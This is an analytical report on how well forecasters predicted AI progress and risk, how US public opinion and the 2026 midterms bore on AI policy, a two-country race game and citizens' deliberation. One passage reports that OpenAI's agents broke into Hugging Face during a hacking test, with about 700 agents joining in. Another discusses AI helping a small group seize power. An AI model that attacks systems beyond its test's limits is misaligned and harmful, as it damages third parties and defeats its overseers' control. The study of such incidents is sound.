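By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
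| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further off for all four results. On average, the experts gave these results two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because language models improving faster than expected could account for all four. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would fit them about 65 times better, but the evidence in the experts' favour is closer to a factor of two and a half.

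Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, expecting cheaper clean hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Individually, they did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. So the superforecasters still had their general ability in 2022, but it gave them no advantage on AI.

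The institute has since set up a larger and more regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly questions to computer scientists, economists and other experts, to superforecasters, and to the general public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as farming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average ratings of people who answered both times:

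| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap. The public hardly moved.

Even the new forecasts were too cautious. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

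Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

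Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, forecast more progress than most but still underestimated it. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

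Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. More than 1,000 published AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions each worth a million dollars. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd had argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and so had some interest in finding that others underestimated the pace of progress. But Todd's own misses are on the list, and the institute's scoring of quite different forecasts also suggests that forecasters underestimated it. The misses are mostly in coding, mathematics and company revenue, and someone who predicted every benchmark score correctly could easily have been wrong about the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected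 that AI would not yet have had a large effect on total economic output or employment.

### From speed to risk

People who were wrong about how fast AI would improve were not necessarily wrong about how dangerous it is. The tournament's forecasts show that the two beliefs were only loosely connected. Participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, would say by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of mental work) existed. The median superforecaster's estimate was 75 per cent and the median AI expert's was 87 per cent.

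Suppose AI can cause extinction only if such a system exists. Then the chance of extinction, given that it does, is

superforecasters: 0.38 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.5 per cent

AI experts: 3 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 3.4 per cent

If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' estimate of 87 per cent and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction would have risen only from 0.38 to 0.44 per cent, so nearly all of the disagreement was about what happens after the AI arrives. The calculation is rough, because only five AI experts and about 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom, but the conclusion would hold unless the result changed a great deal.

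It leaves out when AI will arrive. People would have much less time to learn to control AI that arrives in 2030 than AI that arrives in 2090, so the 0.5 per cent might need to rise. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave slow change as a reason for doubting that humanity could die out soon. When AI's abilities change faster than that assumption allows, it deserves less trust as an argument about AI's effects. Their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing every human being, are unaffected.

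The public expected slower AI progress than experts or superforecasters did, but was less hopeful about its effects. In spring 2026, 42 per cent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. If the public learned to forecast AI's progress as superforecasters do, it might become less worried.

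### Knowledge of AI or better habits

Perhaps skill at forecasting politics does not carry over to a subject with no precedent, and knowledge of AI matters more. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) suggests that the skill might not carry over because forecasters learn from quick feedback, which questions about the distant future don't provide. A habit that helps on short-range questions, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, may even be harmful over a longer period.

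The experts' lead in the tournament supports this view, and so do the panel's predictions of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the superforecasters expected this by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI had drawn level by 2026. All three groups' predictions were probably too late again, but the superforecasters, who knew the most about forecasting, came closest.

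Knowledge of AI is not enough, however. The researchers who expected a Millennium-class proof in 2054 had published at leading AI conferences. Knowing how the systems work seems to be different from knowing how fast they improve. Forecasters who followed the pace of progress closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants in a survey for people interested in the subject came fairly close, except on a test of hacking ability.

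Todd blamed most of the errors in the earlier forecasts on two mistakes: expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again, and misreading test scores. A system that goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a hard test has doubled its score, so a step of the same size from 10 per cent would take it to 20, not 12. Todd's forecasts improved after both mistakes were corrected, and a non-specialist could learn to avoid either one in an afternoon.

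That makes the rival explanation more attractive, which is that the superforecasters of 2022 had too little time and information, and that good habits will correct their views as evidence comes in. The panel's results fit this explanation. By spring 2026 the superforecasters, who had previously expected slower progress than the experts, expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the date the experts gave. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that every group it reviewed had brought its forecasts of human-level AI forward in recent years.

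A shortage of time can't fully explain the mistake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI forecasting systems, which now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, make the same mistake about AI. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander calls the field an anomaly, in which techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail, but some of the experts he consulted saw no anomaly. Since most AI questions depend on the same pace of progress, a forecaster who misjudges that pace will get dozens of questions wrong together, and a long list of failures may amount to only a few independent ones.

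Good reasoning habits seem to correct forecasters' errors about the speed of AI progress, but the corrections have repeatedly come late. An early analysis by Open Philanthropy had already found that people in a Metaculus tournament underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Forecasts of AI risk show no sign of correction in either direction. The sceptics of 2023 had ample time to revise their estimates, but their median moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

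The third premise requires only that people judge AI better after learning to reason than they did before, so for public education it may be more relevant to compare superforecasters with the public than with AI experts. Both tournament groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have fallen at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The public also expected AI to need until 2037 to manage eight-hour tasks, nine years later than the superforecasters did. These results support the premise only weakly, because superforecasters also have more education, more interest in the news and more practice. A direct test would teach forecasting to randomly chosen members of the public and compare the accuracy of their predictions about AI with that of an untrained group.

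### Whether skill makes people more partisan

Better reasoning could also do harm if people used it to defend what their side already believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) reported such an effect in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
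| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream, since 84 per cent of those who didn't use it improved, compared with 75 per cent of those who did. Someone who looked only at the largest number might conclude that the cream works. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers got the right answer more often.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. With this version, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. When it didn't, many settled for the tempting wrong answer, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic only when they dislike their first impression.

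If this were generally true, teaching statistics could make disputes about AI worse once the parties took opposite sides. But the finding has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, repeated the experiment using a method of analysis they had committed to in advance, and did not find that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no such link in a large random sample of Americans.

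These failures remove most of the reason to fear that numeracy makes people more partisan, but they don't show that it makes people less partisan, as supporters of better public reasoning would need. Numeracy is also only one part of general reasoning, and a willingness to check welcome conclusions as carefully as unwelcome ones may matter more.

Group loyalty might also have influenced the forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. The researchers thought it more likely that the forecasters were reasoning sensibly, since people whose judgement you trust have probably seen important new evidence if they change their minds. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this reasoning from conformity.

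### No answer key

The scores for 2022 to 2026 cover benchmarks, revenue and prizes. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction in the same way, because no one would be left to do it if AI killed everyone, and a safe century would barely favour either side. The superforecasters gave a safe century a probability of 99.62 per cent and the AI experts gave it 97 per cent. If the century passes safely, a judge who began undecided between them should end up only 50.7 per cent confident that the superforecasters were right. Settling the matter would require observing a few hundred similar planets. Even between the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12 per cent, and the worried group, who put it at 20 per cent, a safe century would raise the judge's confidence in the sceptics only to about 56 per cent.

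The tournament's organisers rewarded answers to these questions by paying participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives people a reason to think hard and take others' arguments seriously, but it can't expose an error that everyone shares.

Another substitute is to trust the long-range views of people who have done well on short-range questions. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of any long-range risk. The most accurate quarter was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because the participants differed little in accuracy and few of the questions concerned AI.

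More forecasts can be checked in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of human-level AI by then, and the AI experts gave 9 per cent. The panel has also begun to ask about harms that people would survive and could measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers smaller disasters and losses from cybercrime, as well as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A group that repeatedly underestimated the smaller harms would lose some credibility on the larger one, although accuracy about fraud may not carry over to extinction.

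Researchers can also check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with one another, without waiting for the outcomes. A survey after the tournament defined "transformative AI" as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent, and asked participants for the chance of it by 2070. They also estimated the chance of such a year by 2100, whatever the cause. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Yet in Hadshar's figures, the median AI expert gave 15 per cent for 2070 and 5 per cent for 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 3.8 and 3 per cent. At least some people in both groups must have contradicted themselves. The mistake resembles the conjunction fallacy, since mentioning AI seems to have made the same growth more believable.

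## From public beliefs to decisions about AI

Accurate beliefs about AI lower the risk only if somebody with power acts on them. The United States in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of this fourth premise, because most Americans were already worried about AI without having taken any course in reasoning, and they were about to elect a new Congress.

### Worry is already common

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Most Democrats (76 per cent) and most Republicans (54 per cent) said too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same week, found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. About 86 per cent would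 make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

These polls suggest that the public already worries about AI, so there is little need to teach people to reason just to make them worry. But the polls can't show whether the public judges AI accurately. Someone could honestly answer "somewhat concerned" whether they put the chance of extinction from AI at 20 per cent or, like the median superforecaster, well below 1 per cent.

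Better reasoning could still help worried people decide what to do. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. The two dangers call for partly different measures. Checking who buys access to a powerful system may stop a terrorist, but it doesn't help if the system's makers can't control it.

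Few people know much about the measures being proposed. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that awareness of the technology was rising but uneven. People also give opinions on policies they know nothing about. In the late 1970s the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. "Independent safety standards" could mean a law that makes companies publish a safety plan or one that lets a regulator block a new system. Supporters of either law could cite the 86 per cent, so a legislator can learn from the poll that acting is popular but not which bill to vote for.

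Voters who want action also have trouble deciding whom to trust with it. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. People who distrust everyone involved have to judge the proposals themselves, and a course in weighing evidence might help them.

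According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity has risen from 42 to 61 per cent since 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. Both groups could see AI improve enormously over those years, so the change does not look like a whole population learning from the same evidence. Many people probably took their cue from politicians they liked or disliked. A more charitable explanation is that liberals reasonably thought the danger had grown because they did not trust a Republican president to manage it. The polls can't show which explanation is right.

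Support for regulation is less partisan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that even among people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 per cent agreed.

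### From worry to votes

Politicians can safely ignore a worry that doesn't affect how people vote. In an October poll reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35 per cent of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 69 per cent for health care and 64 per cent for the war with Iran. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress*, report that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, while twice as many said the same of the cost of living.

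By contrast, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from election day in which 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. Including data centres probably explains much of the apparent difference. Data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI runs on, use a great deal of electricity, and voters are angry about energy prices. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the electricity bill may have no view about human extinction.

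Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would be most important to voters in November. AI and data centres were included by 6 per cent, and inflation and the cost of living by 93 per cent. The 6 per cent isn't comparable to the 35 per cent, because people in the October poll could name more than three issues and the two polls were six months apart. Still, if the staff underestimated how much their voters cared about AI, the voters' concern had less effect on Congress than it might have.

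The election gave them a reason to reconsider. AI and cryptocurrency businesses had funded super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side these groups backed lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Gage found that two groups campaigning against the AI industry had opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

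It may not have been such a blow. Stan notes that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. A month before the vote, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found the Democrats eight points ahead and President Trump's approval at 30 per cent. Many of these candidates would probably have lost whatever they thought about AI. To find out how much the issue hurt them, somebody would have to compare them with similar Republicans who took no AI money.

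Local ballots on data centres are better evidence, because voters were deciding one question at a time. Gage counts 41 such measures across ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. Public opinion clearly changed decisions there, but it is doubtful that this reduced AI risk, since a company that can't build in one county can usually build in another. The votes could slow AI development if enough places refuse. But a voter who wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and had time to think about it, would probably not start by blocking local data centres.

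### Whether policy follows opinion

Political scientists have long argued about how much public opinion affects policy. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with later changes in policy. When both changed, they moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time, compared with the roughly half expected if opinion had no effect. They moved together more often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. State governments seem less responsive. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips's *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) examined 39 policies and found that states did what a majority of their residents wanted only about half the time.

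Martin Gilens and Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to federal policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government had adopted each change within four years. They then compared the influence of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. The views of people with middle incomes seemed to matter when considered alone, but their effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page controlled for the other two groups. The government adopted 18 per cent of the changes that about one in five affluent people supported, and 45 per cent of those that four in five supported.

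Critics replied that the middle and the rich usually want the same thing. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), pointed out that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often, 53 per cent of the time to the middle's 47. When two groups' opinions are so similar, it is also hard to tell statistically which group had the effect. Gilens and Page's model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in which proposals passed.

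The critics argue persuasively that ordinary Americans often get what they want. But supporters of better public reasoning need the stronger claim that policy would change if ordinary people changed their minds. If ordinary people get their way only when the rich happen to agree, improving only ordinary people's judgement would not change policy. A national school course would also teach the children of the rich, so the two groups' opinions might move together. A course aimed only at people who reason badly would be less likely to change policy if those people also have the least influence.

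Both sides accept that American government favours the status quo. Gilens and Page found that even when about 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only 43 per cent of the time. So 86 per cent support for AI safety standards is no reason by itself to expect them soon. Page and Shapiro's finding about prominent issues suggests that making AI a higher priority for voters could matter more than persuading the remaining 14 per cent. Training in reasoning may not make it a higher priority, because someone who reasons well and believes AI is dangerous can still base their vote on health care.

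### What moved AI policy in 2025 and 2026

California shows that the law can change without much change in public opinion. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI systems take precautions against catastrophe, although polls commissioned by its supporters had found majorities in favour. A year later he signed SB 53. Pew Research Center surveys found about half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in both years, so rising public concern does not explain the different outcome.

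The bill and its supporters had changed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but drops the most contested duties in the earlier bill. After vetoing that bill, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, endorsed it. Careful reasoning about AI did influence this law, but it came from a small group of experts whom the governor had asked for help.

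New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Before signing the act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). States seem to have learned from one another's bills. Public concern made these laws safe to vote for, but we can't conclude from polls that it caused them.

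The clearest decision in Washington in 2025 was to leave such laws alone. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Public worry may have helped, but so did governors and attorneys general defending their states' powers, campaigners for children's online safety, and a Tennessee senator who wanted to protect country musicians from AI imitations. Few of them had human extinction in mind. People can support a useful decision about AI for other reasons, and better public reasoning might have added nothing here.

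Events and insiders set much of the agenda in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. The polls that found such widespread worry came after these events.

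The order of events suggests that public concern was partly a result of the incident and the warnings. This is a sensible way for the public to respond, since most people can't examine an AI system but can notice when those who build it ask for help. The same events make it harder to credit the public with changing the companies' minds. Their employees had better information than any voter, and the executives had motives besides safety, since a rule that slows every company hurts each of them much less than slowing down alone would.

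The companies' political spending seems to have responded to voters. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the industry's super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. But the backlash had not led to the decision that would matter most, which is to slow AI development for everyone. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump resisted a slowdown because it might give China an advantage.

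### One reckless developer

Trump's worry about China is one form of an objection that would defeat the fourth premise even in a country where politicians did everything the public wanted. If several companies and states can build dangerous AI, it may not help that most of them act sensibly, because the least cautious one can cause a catastrophe for everyone.

Yudkowsky, who had once hoped to help his cause by "creating rationalists", became one of the bluntest defenders of this objection. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that the leading developers could not save the world just by deciding not to build a dangerous system, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, so weaker developers would build it a little later. He scorned plans to improve public debate by having an AI post sound scientific arguments on Twitter. He allowed that this might be pleasant, but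 did not think it would stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group a year after that.

The arithmetic supports his argument when there are many developers. If ten can build the dangerous system and each has a 90 per cent chance of showing restraint, the chance that all ten do is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 per cent. Raising each developer's chance to 95 per cent raises the overall chance to 60 per cent. But if one developer has no intention of holding back, the overall chance is zero, even if the other nine are certain to show restraint. Better reasoning in only one country, or only among the companies that already listen to their critics, could therefore leave the chance at zero.

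Supporters reply that governments and companies can agree to hold back together, but will do so only if they share an understanding of the danger. Yudkowsky now seems to accept much of this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international ban and address the general public. He still doesn't expect better public debate to be enough, but it is hard to imagine a treaty on that scale without it.

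### A race between two countries

A simple game makes it possible to see when each side is right. Countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or race to build powerful AI. A country that gets there alone gains 10, the other gains nothing, and if they make the same choice each can expect 5. If either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both of them 100. If both hold back, there is none. The table gives A's expected payoff:

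| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5 | 0 − 100p |
| A races | 10 − 100p | 5 − 100p |

Leaving the catastrophe aside, racing is worth 5 more to A whatever B does. Holding back prevents the catastrophe only if B holds back too. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will, A does better to hold back when

100 × p × q > 5

Yudkowsky's objection is the case where q is zero. A may fully understand that the danger is enormous, but it still races because its restraint would prevent nothing, and more reasoning in A would not change that.

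Now suppose that p is really 12 per cent, but both governments believe it is 1 per cent. Each thinks that racing against a rival who holds back is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 5 it would get if both held back, so both race. If only A discovers the truth, A still expects B to race, and races too. If both discover it, and each knows that the other has, they can stop. Racing alone is now worth 10 − 12 = −2, so neither has any reason to break an agreement to hold back. Shared understanding makes that agreement possible, as its supporters claim, but it has to reach both countries.

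When the danger is smaller, shared understanding is not enough. If p is 2.1 per cent, both countries do better by holding back (5 each) than by racing (2.9 each), but each would do better still by cheating, which is worth 7.9. They therefore need inspectors who can detect cheating, and a penalty for it that is larger than 2.9. Accurate beliefs might lead the two countries to negotiate a treaty with these terms, but would not make them keep it.

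The 2.1 and 12 per cent figures are the median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, in the 2022 tournament. They cover the overall risk, not just the part that racing adds, so they only roughly match the risk in the game. But they show that well-informed people disagree enough to change what a treaty would need. The size of the loss from a catastrophe matters just as much. A government that set it at 1,000 instead of 100 would have no reason to cheat even if the risk were 2.1 per cent.

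In the game, two countries racing are no more dangerous than one, which understates the benefit of holding back. In reality, a country with no close rival could take more time over safety, and a company with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing. So holding back alone may reduce the risk a little. This would help most when only a few developers are racing, and least when anyone with rented computers can join.

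The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a partly encouraging precedent. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had grown for years before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Public concern and understanding helped to produce a treaty, but only for tests that each side could detect from a distance. An agreement on AI would also be hard to verify, because a computer training a dangerous system looks much like one doing something harmless.

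### Who gets the prize

Another argument for better public reasoning comes from people who fear that a leader or small group could use advanced AI to take permanent control of a country. Doing so usually requires the cooperation of people who would be worse off as a result. If voters and legislators understand their own interests, a would-be ruler will struggle to persuade them to give up their power in a referendum or parliamentary vote, which is why rulers who dismantle democracies so often begin by attacking the press.

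Control of information also matters in sudden seizures of power. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a military coup is largely a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid a fight and end up on the winning side, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters capture the broadcasting station to make their victory look certain. Officers would be harder to rush into joining if they could judge claims of victory well and knew that their colleagues could too.

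The race between A and B can include this argument. So far A's payoffs have belonged to the country as a whole. Suppose instead that if A wins, a small group keeps much of the prize, so that ordinary citizens get 6 instead of 10. If both countries race, citizens can expect 3. If both hold back, the gains arrive more slowly, but citizens still get 5. At a p of 2.1 per cent, A's leaders would race even if they were certain that B would hold back. But A's citizens would now prefer A to hold back if they thought B was at least 73 per cent likely to do the same. They would have changed their minds because they had worked out who would benefit, even though they were no more worried about catastrophe than before.

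So the objection from competition only partly applies to this argument, because the argument gives people a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on their forecasts of AI risk. The objection still applies if B is sure to race, since the citizens of A then do better by racing too, and a leader can always tell them that B is sure to race. Checking that claim is a good use of public reasoning, although much of the evidence will be secret.

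The argument is also weakest where advanced AI would change politics most. Rulers who need soldiers, officials and taxpayers have to keep them cooperative, but a ruler whose AI systems can do their work may seize power before the public can respond. Citizens who understand their interests would have to act earlier, while rulers still need their cooperation, for example by opposing laws that put such systems under one person's command. Leaders may also make private deals with the companies that own the systems, and voters might never hear about them.

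### Citizens with time to think

Polls record what people think before they have studied a subject. Citizens' assemblies, and similar exercises called deliberative polls, are designed to show what people would think after studying it. Organisers choose people at random, give them balanced information and access to experts, and have them discuss the subject in small groups.

In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, with 36 members in total, spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jurors preferred accuracy when the system diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Ordinary people can evidently make sensible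 distinctions about AI when they have five days to consider it, but a poll asking whether they are concerned would rarely show this.

Larger exercises have covered narrow subjects. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Most concluded, for example, that a chatbot may use a person's past conversations as long as the person knows about it. Meta, which makes chatbots, had chosen the topic. The organiser of such an event decides what the public deliberates about, and a company is unlikely to ask the public whether it should stop making its product.

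One exercise did change an AI system. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. About half of the public's rules overlapped with the ones Anthropic already used. The company later added a principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. This change was small and did not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its competitors. The participants also voted on short statements online instead of discussing them at length.

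The best evidence on whether deliberation has lasting effects comes from subjects other than AI. In 2019 more than 500 randomly selected American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other national issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (James Fishkin and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a control group about a year later. The two groups still differed in how they voted, which the researchers attribute to a lasting interest in politics. This is more than most debiasing courses can show after a year, but the lasting effect was mainly greater engagement rather than a measured improvement in judgement.

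Deliberation has most influence on governments that promise to respond to it. Ireland's parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and promised to respond to its recommendations. The assembly recommended ending the ban, a parliamentary committee considered its report, and in May 2018 two thirds of voters chose to end the ban in a referendum. When Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, it invited 60 randomly chosen citizens to spend three weekends discussing AI. They produced recommendations for the European Union, but it had not promised to respond to them.

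## Training a small number of people instead of the public

Some people who had hoped to improve everyone's reasoning chose to focus instead on those who work, or might work, on AI, because there are few of them and their daily decisions directly affect its risks.

The best-known attempt is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in California, which grew out of Yudkowsky's institute.

### From schools and clubs to paying guests

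CFAR's founders at first imagined teaching hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, through schools and local clubs. Yudkowsky worked on a lesson about sunk costs that someone with little training could read aloud to a group. But by the first workshops in 2012, the founders had mostly settled on teaching people who would pay to attend and then practise.

CFAR was slow to make clear that it meant to train a small number of people rather than the public. Its early website described a community of tens of thousands and discussed society's political and technological future, so many supporters kept believing that it meant to teach the whole population. Anna Salamon, a co-founder who was often in charge, later admitted that CFAR had tried not to disappoint any of its supporters' hopes when raising money. A former colleague disputes her description.

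Between 2012 and 2020, CFAR ran about 60 retreats of four days or more and charged $3,900 for a standard workshop. Participants learned techniques such as goal factoring, which means listing the purposes an activity serves and looking for a better way to achieve each one, and double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Participants applied these techniques to their own careers and projects, and staff were available until late in the evening.

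### What the workshops changed

CFAR studied its results more carefully than most organisations that sell self-improvement, but it never found out whether its participants reasoned better. Its randomised trial in 2012 found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. The trial had few participants and measured many outcomes, so some of these gains could have appeared by chance. CFAR did not publish the results promptly because it thought the trial was too small to be informative, and it later called that decision a mistake.

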